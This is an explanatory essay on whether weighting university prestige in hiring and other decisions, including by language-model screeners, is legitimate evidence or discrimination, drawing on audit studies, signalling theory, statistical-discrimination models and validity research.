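# School and university prestige in AI decisions: when it is legitimate evidence and when it is discrimination

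## What credential prestige is, and three meanings of discrimination

Credential prestige is the standing of the institution that awarded a person's qualification, as distinct from what the person learned there. Employers, admissions officers and lenders have long used it to judge people they don't know. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make some of these judgments, and in experiments several have scored candidates slightly higher when the application named a famous university. One argument for doing this is that famous universities usually choose their students from many strong applicants. An argument against it is that getting into one depends on family income and where a person grew up, as well as on ability. People on both sides use the word "discrimination", often to mean quite different things.

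Two hypothetical applicants, Anna and Beth, apply for a job as a data analyst. Each has a bachelor's degree in economics, the same grades and two years' experience in a similar role. They are the same age and ethnicity. Anna went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Beth went to Framingham State University, a little-known public university in the same state. The employer asks a language model to score every application from 0 to 10. Anna gets 7.8 and Beth gets 7.5.

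Anna and Beth are invented, but their scores are close to what real models have produced. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) tested four models on applications for jobs, scholarships, loans and other awards, changing only the applicant's name and university. On average, the MIT applicants scored 7.76 and the Framingham State applicants 7.47. The models were small or already dated when the paper came out, so the exact gap is a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

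A gap of 0.3 may change nothing if a recruiter reads both applications. But if the software forwards only applications that score above 7.6, Anna gets an interview, while Beth and every later applicant in her position are rejected.

One pair of scores proves little, however, because the same CV can receive different scores. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International sent identical CVs to identical job listings on two recruitment platforms and got different scores back. On one platform, the differences were large enough to separate an interview from a rejection. Beth's 7.5 might have been a 7.9 on another day. To show that the university's name is responsible, a tester has to swap it many times, keep the rest of the application fixed and compare the average scores.

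### The parts of a credential

A line on a CV such as "BSc Economics, MIT" combines at least four things. The first is the credential itself, the qualification in a given subject, which Anna and Beth share. The second is what the holder learned while earning it. The third is the admissions filter, the selection process the holder passed to get in. The fourth is the name's reputation, meaning what people believe when they read it, whether or not they are right.

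These are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, but they don't have to. A student who wins a place at MIT and drops out after a year has passed the filter but has no degree. Beth may have won a place there too and turned it down because she could not afford it. In that case she passed the same filter as Anna, but nothing on her CV shows it. Someone who works through MIT's free online lectures may learn a good deal of economics without passing the filter or earning the degree. A scandal can also damage a university's reputation within a year without changing what its past graduates know.

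Equal grades also do not show whether Anna and Beth learned the same amount. An A may be harder to earn at one university than at the other, and a reader cannot tell from their CVs whether it is.

The sociologist Lauren Rivera's *Ivies, Extracurriculars, and Exclusion* (2011) found that top-tier investment banks, law firms and consultancies valued the prestige of an education rather than its content. The paper draws on 120 interviews and nine months of fieldwork inside one firm's recruiting department. Recruiters credited anyone who had got into a "super-elite" university with superior intellectual and even moral qualities, regardless of how that person performed there. They were impressed by how hard it was to get in, but tended to think the teaching "too abstract" or even "useless" compared with the practical training at less prestigious universities. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes long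 extracts from the paper in *How Elite Firms Hire* (2011).

They also tended to assume that a student at a lesser-known university had chosen it, and they took the choice as a sign of poor judgment. If Beth went to Framingham State because it was the university she could pay for, her choice reflects her parents' savings rather than her judgment.

The recruiters Rivera studied worked for an unusual set of employers. In the extracts that Caplan quoted, roughly a third of the recruiters did not use educational prestige as a signal, meaning an observable fact used to infer a quality they could not observe. Those who had attended top universities themselves were more likely to use it.

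A language model's score is a single number, so the employer cannot tell which part of the credential accounts for Anna's extra 0.3. This matters because the parts call for different responses. An employer who cares about knowledge of economics can test for it. An employer who cares about the admissions filter should give Beth credit for an offer from MIT that she turned down. A consultancy that only wants clients to see "MIT" on its website is not judging Anna's ability.

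### Where models meet prestige

Models may also encounter university names outside hiring. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's test scenarios also covered graduate scholarships, business loans, research grants and proposals to a development agency. In peer review, a manuscript often lists its author's affiliation. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of language models as peer reviewers, paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, to vary prestige while keeping the region roughly constant. Students also ask chatbots where to apply. In that case the model has no candidate to score, and the risk is that it steers students towards or away from famous universities.

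Figures on the use of AI in hiring vary greatly depending on who asks and how. The most useful come from SHRM, the US-based association of human-resources professionals, which surveyed people in the field in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. The report gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. In the survey, 39% of organisations used AI in human resources, and 27% used it for recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in human resources. Recruiting includes tasks such as scheduling interviews, so the share that uses AI to screen applicants is probably below 27%, though SHRM (2026) listed résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses in a summary of the results.

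Other polls report higher figures. MyPerfectResume polled 1,000 American human-resources employees in March 2026 for *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, and 73% of employers reported using AI in hiring decisions. Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go* reports that 39% of the North American employers in a 2025 benchmarking programme screen, match or rank applications with AI. Those employers had volunteered, and most participants in the previous two years had said they did not screen with AI. The reported share rose when the organisers asked a more specific question.

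A figure of 90% also circulates. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeat it in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* with the word "allegedly", and Privacy International's version covers any automated or algorithmic system for ranking or rejecting candidates, which would include a simple keyword filter. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many employers just hand CVs to a general-purpose model, but there are no reliable statistics because of business secrecy.

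It is also unclear how often a person checks the result. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers with automated recruitment probably let software make some decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers had all volunteered, so this is evidence that the practice exists but not of how common it is.

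### Telling apart, wronging, breaking the law

In its older, neutral sense, "discriminate" means to tell things apart, as a wine taster does with vintages. The only purpose of screening is to discriminate between applicants in this sense, so a screener that gave them all the same score would be even-handed but useless.

Castleman and colleagues define precisely what it would mean to tell candidates apart correctly. They treat each of a candidate's attributes as either relevant or irrelevant to the job. A candidate who has all of a rival's relevant attributes and at least one more should rank higher. Candidates with identical relevant attributes should rank as equals, and a screener who can abstain should decline to choose between them.

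If the name of the university is irrelevant, Anna and Beth are equals and the model's 0.3 is a mistake. If "MIT" is a relevant attribute, Anna has everything Beth has plus MIT, so the model is right to put her first. The scheme doesn't show which of these is true. In their own tests, the researchers took the relevant attributes from the qualifications listed in the job description. That is a sensible rule for an experiment, but an employer who leaves MIT out of an advertisement hasn't shown that the name predicts nothing. The name also stands for several things, some of which may be relevant and others not.

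Someone who complains that Beth has suffered discrimination usually means that somebody wronged her, not just that the model distinguished her from Anna. Philosophers tend to ask first whether an act is discriminatory and then whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition, on which an act is discriminatory if it disadvantages a person because of some trait that the person has. An act can meet this definition and still be entirely permissible. Philosophers have variously explained what makes some of these acts wrong by pointing to harm, disrespect and the demeaning message that an act can express.

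Beth's case meets the generic definition only if she was disadvantaged because of her university. Losing an interview is a disadvantage, even if she finds a better job the following week. Whether she lost it *because of* her university depends on what "because" means. One counterfactual test is to change her university to MIT, leave the rest of the application alone, and see whether she gets through. If she does, the software treated her worse because of her university, whether or not it has anything like a motive. Other philosophers think discrimination depends on the discriminator's reasons. On their view, one would first have to decide whether a language model has reasons, or else look at the reasons of the employer who deployed it.

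Philosophers also disagree about which traits can be grounds for discrimination. On the broadest view, any trait can be, even having been born in a pink hospital. A narrower view includes only socially salient traits, which shape how people treat one another across many areas of life, as race and sex do. University attended is a hard case for the narrower view because it matters a great deal in hiring but very little in, say, policing.

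The legal sense of discrimination is narrower still. Anti-discrimination law generally lists protected characteristics, which are traits that employers and others may not use as a basis for certain decisions. In US federal employment law, these include race, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability. Lawyers distinguish two ways of breaking the rule.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. If an employer ignores a little-known university on a man's CV but holds it against a woman, he is treating her worse because of her sex, even if he gives the university as his reason.

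Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. Britain and the EU call it indirect discrimination. A common example is an employer who hires only people with a high-school diploma in a place where Black people are less likely than white people to have one. A rule of hiring only from twenty famous universities works the same way. Whether it is lawful would depend on whom it excludes and how the employer justifies it.

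The university a person attended is not itself a protected characteristic in most legal systems, so the comparison with Anna alone gives Beth no claim. She would need evidence that the employer treated her worse because of a protected trait, or that its preference for famous universities disadvantages a protected group she belongs to more than others.

South Korea is an exception. Its Framework Act on Employment Policy prohibits discrimination "without reasonable cause" based on academic background or alma mater, as well as gender, religion and age, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Despite 'Blind' Recruitment, Academic Background Still Dominates Hiring*. The act has no specific penalties for breaches, and its effect has been limited. The newspaper reports that in 2016 a bank altered interview scores to select graduates of Seoul National University and a few other institutions. A stronger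 bill would stop employers from asking for an applicant's alma mater, and its supporters were aiming for a final vote in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly, Government, and Civic Groups Unite*.

A vendor whose software marked Beth down could reply that no law in her state protects graduates of Framingham State. That may be correct, but it doesn't settle whether the software helps find better analysts or whether marking her down is fair. Similarly, a manager who despises regional universities and throws out Beth's application unread has probably broken no law, but many people would think he had wronged her.

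Basing a decision on a relevant trait can still be discriminatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restaurant owner whose customers are racist and who would lose business by hiring staff of a certain race. Race is relevant to his profits, but refusing to hire on that ground is discriminatory. Conversely, an employer who picks between applicants by tossing a coin ignores everything relevant about them but does not, on the usual understanding, discriminate against the loser. Random variation in a model's scores is more like the coin toss. It is a good reason to distrust the software, but it is not a bias against Beth's university.

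The diploma rule is harder to classify. An employer could adopt it without considering race, and a court could still find it unlawful. Philosophers who define discrimination by the agent's reasons would say this employer has not discriminated by race, while those who look only for a causal explanation would say he has. They would still have to explain what, if anything, made the rule morally wrong.

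## What a school's name is evidence of

Whether an employer has a good reason to prefer Anna depends on what he can infer about her future work from "MIT" on her CV. MIT may have taught her more than Framingham State taught Beth. Or it may have taught her nothing useful and admitted her because she was already capable. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how employers could pay workers more for an education that taught them nothing, even if everyone behaves sensibly.

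### Spence's model

Spence compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer can't see how productive an applicant is and may not find out for some time after hiring. The employer can see only other facts about the applicant. Some of these, such as age and sex, are outside the applicant's control. Spence uses the word "signals" only for facts that applicants can change by spending money or effort, such as their education.

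Suppose half of all workers produce 1 unit each and the other half produce 2. Employers pay people what they expect them to produce. Workers can buy as much education as they like, but it makes none of them more productive. Counting time and effort as well as money, each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker only 0.5, perhaps because she finds the exams easier.

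Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education produces 2 and everyone else produces 1, and they set wages to match. A less productive worker would pay 1.5 for that education and keep 0.5 of his wage. He would get 1 with no education, so he doesn't buy it. A more productive worker pays only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so she does. Employers then find that their educated workers produce 2 and the others produce 1, as they believed. They can tell from the credential who is more productive, even though the education taught no one anything.

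Any cutoff between 1 and 2 would sort workers equally well. Below 1, the less productive workers would buy the education too, and above 2 nobody would. Raising the cutoff from 1.1 to 1.9 only makes the productive workers spend more to prove the same thing. In this example, everyone would be better off if signalling were impossible, because employers would then pay all workers the average, 1.5, which is more than either group ends up with.

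The sorting works only because education is easier for more productive workers. If getting into MIT depended entirely on parents' money, and money had nothing to do with productivity, employers could learn from an MIT degree that an applicant's family was rich, but nothing about how well the applicant would work. *Imperfect Signals* (Graetz, 2023) models a milder version of this problem. In the model, some students acquire skills easily because they are talented, and others because they have a taste for schooling that doesn't affect their productivity. An employer who sees only what they achieved can't tell how much of it came from talent.

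A credential requirement can also persist when it gives employers no information. Suppose employers pay 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Even less productive workers, for whom that education costs 0.4, gain by getting it, since 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. Everyone therefore gets the credential, and employers can't use it to tell who is more productive, but anyone who went without it would be worse off.

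Spence points out that if employers' beliefs drive a group out of a job market, employers get no data that could correct those beliefs. For example, a firm that doesn't hire from Framingham State because it thinks the graduates are weak won't see any of them do well.

### Did the school teach them or pick them?

The main rival to signalling is human capital theory, according to which education raises pay by making people better at their work. Both theories can be partly true. Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, accepts that the evidence rules out either theory as the full explanation, but argues that data can't show how much of the return to education each explains.

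One of his examples is a leading economics and business programme in Colombia that cut its required coursework. The cut greatly reduced graduates' early earnings, which suggests that the courses had taught something useful. But top local employers gave applicants written exams that covered some of the dropped material, so graduates may have earned less because they were worse at the job or only because they did worse on the exams.

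Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, are more optimistic about measuring the split. They estimate that signalling accounts for at most about 25% of the return to education, but warn that the evidence is thin. Their estimate is for years of schooling, so the figure for a famous school's name could be quite different.

Employers seem to treat at least some degrees mainly as signals. *The Impact of Higher Education on Employer Perceptions* (Stans, Ehrmantraut and colleagues, 2025) varied whether the applicants on a set of CVs had completed a master's degree. Human-resources managers preferred a completed master's to a bachelor's, but rated an unfinished master's below a bachelor's, even though the dropout had presumably learned more. These ratings don't show whether the managers were right about dropouts.

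An employer who only wants to predict Anna's work may not care which theory is true. If MIT graduates do better work on average, he should expect better work from her, whether MIT improved its students or merely picked good ones.

The difference does matter if Beth turned down a place at MIT, because her offer is much weaker evidence if MIT mainly teaches people than if it mainly selects them. It also matters to a government deciding whether to pay for more university places, because in Spence's example the extra education adds nothing to what the country produces.

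### How much the name should count

Suppose MIT graduates really are better on average, and the employer has also given Anna and Beth a work test. He then has to combine what he knows about each school with what he knows about each person. Aigner and Cain (1977) give a formula for this in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restating a 1972 model by the economist Edmund Phelps. Phelps was writing about race and sex, but the arithmetic is the same for schools. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains that in Phelps's model, a worker's group matters to the employer only because he can't observe productivity directly.

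The formula assumes that ability within a school follows a bell curve around the school's average, *m*, with variance *s*². Variance is a measure of how spread out the values are. A test score equals a person's true ability plus a random error with variance *e*². The best estimate of ability is then:

[*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × test score + [*e*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × *m*

The two weights add up to 1. If the test is accurate, *e*² is small and nearly all the weight falls on the score. If the test is noisy, a very high score is probably partly luck, so the employer should move his estimate towards the school's average. If ability varies a lot within the school, the average predicts any one graduate's ability poorly, so he should rely more on the test.

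In this illustration, Framingham State's average is 0 and MIT's is 0.5, with *s*² = 1 at both. Anna, from MIT, and Beth, from Framingham State, each score 1 on the test. If the test is rough, with *e*² = 1, the test score and the school average each get a weight of 0.5. The estimates are then 0.75 for Anna and 0.5 for Beth, a gap of 0.25. With a better test, where *e*² = 0.25, the weights are 0.8 for the test score and 0.2 for the school average. The estimates rise to 0.9 and 0.8, and the gap falls to 0.10.

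| Test | Weight on the score | Weight on the school's average | Gap at equal scores | Extra score Beth needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | – |
| Rough (*e*² = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Good (*e*² = 0.25) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Perfect (*e*² = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference of 0.5 between the schools is invented, but a similar gap exists in China. *Employer Learning and the Dynamics of Returns to Universities* (Démurger, Hanushek and Zhang, 2024) compared graduates' scores in the national college entrance exam, converted to a scale with a standard deviation of 1. Among those born since 1980, graduates of elite universities averaged 0.89 and other graduates averaged 0.29, though the groups overlapped considerably. These scores don't show how much the groups differ in performance at work.

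The *warranted weight* of prestige is the influence it should have on an estimate of a candidate's performance, given everything else the decision-maker knows about the candidate. In the example, prestige should put Anna ahead by 0.25 after the rough test and by 0.10 after the good one. *Excess weight* is the amount by which prestige's actual influence exceeds its warranted weight. If a screener puts Anna 0.3 ahead because of prestige, the excess is 0.2 after the good test and 0.05 after the rough one.

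We therefore can't tell whether a gap is justified from its size unless we also know what else was in the application. The language-model experiment found a difference of 0.3 between MIT and Framingham State applicants, but we can't compare that with these figures without knowing how much ability one point on its scale represents. A fixed bonus for MIT graduates would also be wrong for most of them, because the right amount changes with the other evidence.

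Economists call this kind of reasoning *statistical discrimination*, which means treating a person according to their group's average because information about the individual is incomplete. Aigner and Cain doubted that it could explain much of the discrimination in labour markets. They argued that if employers have the averages right, groups that are equally productive on average will generally earn the same on average. Individuals can still lose out, however. If Beth is much better than her school and test score suggest, she will earn less than she is worth, and we can't tell from the formula whether this wrongs her.

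Aigner and Cain also expected competition to drive out employers who get the averages wrong, because they would overpay some workers and lose others to rivals. But they noted that a mistake can survive if all employers make it. That may have seemed unlikely in 1977, but it is easier to imagine if many employers screen applicants with the same few language models.

The name can matter even if two schools' students have the same average ability. Suppose both average 0, but the employer knows how to read an MIT transcript and finds Framingham State's hard to interpret, so the error variance is 0.25 for Anna and 1 for Beth. If both transcripts indicate an ability of 1.5, his best estimates are 1.2 for Anna and 0.75 for Beth. If both indicate −1.5, he ranks Beth higher, with estimates of −0.75 for her and −1.2 for Anna. Aigner and Cain discuss the same effect for race, citing evidence that the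 SAT, an American college-entrance test, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. The employer has no reason to think less of Beth's university, but he needs a better way to assess her, such as a test that both applicants take.

### When the name adds little, and when it counts twice

As evidence about the individual improves, the school's name adds less. The better evidence is said to *screen off* the name. In the example, the gap between Anna and Beth is 0.25 with one rough test, 0.17 with the average of two such tests, and 0.05 with the average of nine.

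Something similar seems to have happened in Colombia, which introduced exit exams for particular degree courses. Graduates apparently put the results on their CVs, and a 2017 study by W. Bentley MacLeod and others found that employers relied less on a college's reputation once the results were available. Démurger and colleagues, who describe the study, say it offers no direct evidence that the exams measured skill reliably.

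Ordinary items on a CV can also give an employer much of the information that a university's admissions filter provides. Using a separate survey of Chinese graduates from 2003, Démurger and colleagues found that items such as a pass in an advanced English test, a second major, a merit scholarship and an internship together explained 64% of the variation in entrance-exam scores.

But a test score makes a school's name redundant only for the qualities the test measures. Graetz points out that a degree is a coarse signal, average grades are noisy, and a maths score in the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, is precise but narrow. If MIT selects for persistence as well as maths ability, its name is still useful evidence for a job that requires persistence, even when the employer has an accurate maths score.

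Some evidence makes a school's name more useful. If both universities grade on a curve, Anna's A shows only that she did well compared with other MIT students, so an employer needs to know how strong those students were to judge her ability. The full gap of 0.5 between Anna and Beth would then remain even if their grades were equal, because each grade measures how far the student is above her own school's average.

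The formula also assumes that errors in the test are unrelated to the school, which is often untrue of real CVs. Suppose a bank takes interns only from MIT and picks them by lottery. On the earlier numbers, a screener should raise the estimate of Anna by 0.5 for MIT but no further for the internship, since every MIT student who applied had the same chance of getting it. A screener who adds another 0.5 for the bank has counted MIT twice.

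Banks don't pick interns at random, so an internship is usually some evidence beyond the university's name. But a screener should allow for how much the name helped the candidate get it. If Anna and Beth both won internships at a bank that rarely looks beyond famous universities, the internship should count for more on Beth's CV. A reference from a famous professor should also count for more on Beth's, because Anna could easily meet such professors at her own university.

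### What employers learn after hiring

Once Anna and Beth start work, their employer learns more each month about how well they do the job. If he was using "MIT" as a stand-in for ability, the name should gradually have less influence on what he pays them. Economists call this process *employer learning*.

Checking whether the pay gap between graduates of famous and ordinary schools closes over time won't show whether employers judge new graduates by their school's average. Altonji and Pierret (2001) explain why in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, which builds on a 1996 paper by Henry Farber and Robert Gibbons. If employers have the averages right, later experience confirms them. MIT graduates who produce 0.5 more on average than Framingham State graduates in their first year still do so in their tenth, so their average pay stays higher by the same amount. But the pay of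 individuals within each school changes, as strong Framingham State graduates move up and weak MIT graduates move down.

Altonji and Pierret got around the problem by using a measure of ability that employers generally could not see. A long-running American survey had given its participants the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), a military aptitude test. If employers use schooling as a stand-in for ability, schooling's effect on the pay of men with equal AFQT scores should shrink as they gain experience, while the effect of the scores should grow. Altonji and Pierret found both changes in the survey data.

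In the earlier example, the employer pays equally able graduates of the two schools 0.5 apart before he has any individual evidence. That gap averages 0.25 after one rough observation and 0.05 after nine, although the two schools' averages never converge. Altonji and Pierret mention school quality as something employers can easily observe, but they tested years of education.

Employers may take years to learn how good a worker is. Ablay and Lange estimate from Armed Forces Qualification Test scores that employers' initial errors about a worker halved in about three years for Americans born between 1957 and 1964, and in about eight years for those born between 1980 and 1984.

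Démurger and colleagues tested prestige itself. China's government designated a group of elite universities in 1995, and by 2006 the group included 116 of the country's more than 2,000 institutions. The researchers used a 2013 survey of urban workers that recorded each person's starting and current pay in their current job. Their main results concern people born since 1980, who went to university after China began greatly expanding higher education in 1999.

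In this group, elite graduates earned 19.8% more than other graduates on average. Among people with the same entrance-exam score, the difference was about 6%, too small to distinguish from zero. But this difference changed a lot over a career. Elite graduates started out earning about a third more than others with the same score, but three to five years into their careers, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Studies from Israel, Chile and Japan, which Démurger and colleagues cite, also found that prestige mattered less as careers went on.

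In China, the premium later rose again. Among people with more than five years' experience, 53% of elite graduates had reached at least a middle-management or equivalent professional rank, compared with 39% of other graduates. There had been no significant difference in the first five years. Démurger and colleagues suggest that elite graduates are promoted more because promoting them costs their employer less. In their account, a worker's own employer learns more about her ability than other employers do. Other employers take a promotion as a sign that she is good and try to hire her, so her employer has to raise her pay. They are less surprised when an elite graduate is promoted, so the raise can be smaller. If so, a school's name could influence careers long after the employer knows how good the person is. The researchers lacked the dates of the promotions, so they could not test this explanation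 directly.

The early fall in the premium is also hard to explain, because it appears even without adjusting for exam scores. Farber and Gibbons's argument implies that this unadjusted premium should hold steady if employers correctly judge how elite and other graduates perform on average. Employers may have expected too much of elite graduates at first and then corrected themselves, which would mean they gave the school's name too much weight when hiring. Alternatively, other graduates may have caught up by learning faster at work. The estimates are also imprecise, since they rest on a few hundred people and their memories of their starting salaries.

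In China, an exam score one standard deviation higher went with about 16% more pay. This pay gap barely changed with experience, unlike the gap linked to AFQT scores in Altonji and Pierret's study. Employers apparently recognised from the start the skills the exam measured, presumably through CVs and interviews.

*Beyond Signaling and Human Capital* (Arcidiacono, Bayer and Hizmo, 2010) found much the same for American graduates by comparing men who had stopped at high school with men who had a four-year degree. For the high-school group, scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test had almost no relation to pay at first, but after ten years a score one standard deviation higher went with about 13% more pay. For college graduates, the difference was nearly 15% at the start and hardly grew. The researchers concluded that employers see graduates' ability almost perfectly from the beginning.

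Their results on race fit this conclusion. Black high-school graduates had starting pay about 6% lower than white graduates with the same scores, as one would expect if employers were relying on group averages. Among college graduates with the same scores, Black workers started on no less than white workers, and if anything earned more.

This doesn't show whether employers should care about a university's name. Arcidiacono and colleagues had no data on which college the men attended or on their grades, and they suggest that the college may be one of the main ways employers learn about ability. Employers could also learn much of this from other information on a CV. Among the 224 people with SAT scores on record, those scores, their subject, their years in college and their race explained about 70% of the variation in AFQT results. Employers may therefore need the name to judge ability mainly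 when they lack this other information.

A language model screening someone ten years into a career has her job titles but not her employer's direct knowledge of her work. Given those titles, her university's name should add little information. But if prestige helps people win promotions, as it may in China, some of the titles already reflect the name, and a model that gives full credit for both will count the name twice.

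## How well prestige predicts performance and success

Doing a job well and getting ahead are different outcomes, and prestige predicts them to different degrees. Getting ahead means being hired, well paid and promoted, which depends partly on what other people think of a person's school. If every bank prefers MIT graduates, those graduates will earn more than Framingham State graduates even if they are no better at banking. Their higher pay would then be a result of the preference, so a bank could not cite it as proof that the preference was right.

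Tests of screening software can be circular in the same way. Suppose a vendor tests its model by checking whether applicants with high scores went on to get interviews and raises. If the managers who decided on these favoured famous schools, a model that favours the same schools will pass the test, whether or not the applicants could do the work.

### Doing the work

Taras, Shah and colleagues (2020) measured work more directly. They described their study in a *Harvard Business Review* article, which the *NZ Herald* reprinted. For two months, they followed 28,339 students from 294 universities in 79 countries who worked in international online teams on consulting projects for real companies. The universities ranged from the top 10 to about 20,000th place in the worldwide Webometrics ranking. The researchers tracked the quality of the students' output and skills such as cooperation, leadership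 and language proficiency, according to NYSSCPA's *Workers From Elite Schools Perform Better, But Only Slightly* (2020).

After adjusting for age, gender and year of study, they found that performance improved by 1.9% for every 1,000 places in the ranking. The difference between graduates of a top university and those of an average one, about 10,000 places lower, was 19%. But most employers choose between applicants whose universities are ranked much closer together. At the same rate, a gap of 200 places would mean a difference in performance of about 0.4%.

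The 19% is exactly ten times the 1.9%, so both figures seem to come from fitting one straight line to the whole ranking. A straight line would not show a steep drop near the top. If most of the difference lies between the first 100 universities and the next 1,000, the name "MIT" is better evidence than the average slope suggests. The percentages also don't show how much students at the same university differed, which an employer would need to know to combine the university's name with a test score.

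Because the 1.9% figure adjusts for so little, it is closer to what an employer should expect when he knows almost nothing else about the applicants than to the weight he should give a university's name in a full application. Students at higher-ranked universities also had better English, higher scores on cognitive tests and stronger technical and writing skills. Once an employer has learned some of this from a CV or a test, the name should count for less. Good English also probably matters more in an international online team than in Anna's office.

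Taras and colleagues found that students from higher-ranked universities did not differ from other students in motivation or work ethic. They did tend to focus on the task at the expense of relationships with teammates, and some were less friendly and more prone to conflict. The researchers suspect this could sometimes cancel out these students' advantage.

The differences in pay are much larger. Graduates of the top ten American colleges earned an average of $72,160 early in their careers, 47% more than graduates of ten colleges in the City University of New York system. After six years the gap was 108%. These aren't the same universities as in the performance comparison, and pay also depends on subject and occupation, so the figures don't prove that anyone was overpaid. But an employer who judged performance by pay would probably think universities differ far more than the project results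 suggest.

### What an employer could use instead

Personnel psychologists call the correlation between candidates' scores on a hiring method and their job performance the method's *validity*. A validity of 0 means the method is useless, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. If the validity is 0.42, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above average should perform about 0.42 standard deviations above average at work.

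For years, the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which Plum's *Schmidt & Hunter (1998) Meta-Analysis Explained* summarises. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that many such figures were too high. Their revised figure for cognitive tests, 0.31, rests on 20th-century data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives 0.22 for the 21st century. The figure for grades comes from *Making the grade* (2024), which combines 114 estimates.

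| Method | 1998 figure | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | – | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive-ability test | 0.51 | 0.31, then 0.22 |
| Grades | – | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | – | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | – |
| Level of education | 0.10 | – |

None of these figures is for prestige. "Level of education" refers to how much education people have, and Anna and Beth have the same amount. But structured interviews and job knowledge tests have a good record of predicting performance. If an employer gives Anna and Beth either one, the university's name should add less to the prediction, according to the earlier formula.

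Many of the underlying studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, so their evidence is still partly circular. A supervisor impressed by MIT may rate Anna's work more generously.

### Why a firm's own staff can mislead it

The older validity figures were too high mainly because researchers had overcorrected for *range restriction*. A firm can measure job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired the applicants with the highest test scores, scores vary less among its staff than among its applicants, so the measured correlation between scores and performance is too low. Researchers correct for this by scaling the correlation up.

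How much to scale up the correlation depends on how the firm chose its staff. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among its staff is 0.6 of the spread among applicants, so the correlation should be raised by 67%. If the firm hired by another method only moderately related to the test, the correction is usually less than 10%. Earlier reviewers often applied large corrections to studies of the second kind. Sackett and colleagues recommend leaving most of those studies uncorrected, though other specialists dispute this.

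Prestige is likely to need a large correction at firms that select on it directly. In the earlier example, ability averages 0.5 at MIT and 0 at Framingham State, and the employer has only a rough test. Suppose he correctly combines the school's average with the test score and hires everyone whose estimated ability is at least 1. MIT applicants then need a test score of 1.5, and Framingham State applicants need a 2. The applicants from the two schools differ by 0.5 on average, but the hires differ by only about 0.1, because the few Framingham State applicants who were hired were exceptional. If the employer looked only at his staff, he would conclude that the school's name predicted very little about ability, even though he was right to use it.

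He would learn more by comparing his borderline hires from each school. In this example, both groups have an expected ability of 1. If the borderline hires from Framingham State regularly did better than those from MIT, he would have been demanding too much of Framingham State applicants, a sign that he gave prestige too much weight. A firm that hires only from MIT can't make this comparison.

### Getting ahead

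Fewer than one in 200 Americans attend an "Ivy-Plus" college, meaning one of the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT or Stanford. Yet a quarter of US senators and more than a tenth of Fortune 500 chief executives attended one. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders*, tried to find out whether these colleges cause such success or just admit people who would have succeeded anyway.

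One study linked admissions records from several colleges to test scores and tax records, and compared applicants whom an Ivy-Plus college had waitlisted. The colleges waitlisted about 10% of applicants and eventually admitted 3.3% of those. Admission from the waiting list may depend on something like whether the orchestra needs a particular instrument, which should have little to do with how an applicant's career turns out.

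Colleges could still have been picking the most promising people from the waiting list. To check, the economists looked at whether the same applicants got into other Ivy-Plus colleges. Applicants whom one college admitted in the normal way had a 50% chance of getting into another, compared with less than 10% for those it rejected outright. But applicants admitted from the waiting list were no more likely to get in elsewhere than those who stayed on it. If the colleges look for broadly the same qualities, this suggests that the college had not seen extra promise in the people it took from the list. Those people were more likely to have very rich parents or a parent who had attended the college, but leaving such applicants out barely changed the results.

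Attending an Ivy-Plus college rather than the average highly selective public flagship (a group that includes Berkeley and Michigan) raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%, nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. Chetty and colleagues reported slightly different estimates in their 2023 working paper, with increases from 10.4% to 15.0% for top earnings, from 6.2% to 11.7% for graduate school and from 8.0% to 24.5% for prestigious firms. In a separate comparison that also covered less selective public universities, including those in the California State system, Ivy-Plus colleges still raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% the most.

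Attending an Ivy-Plus college had a small effect on average earnings, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The benefits were concentrated at the very top of the income distribution, where large gains in income barely change the main measure, a person's rank in that distribution. Moving from the 97th percentile to the 99th can mean a great deal more money, but it raises a person's rank by only two percentiles.

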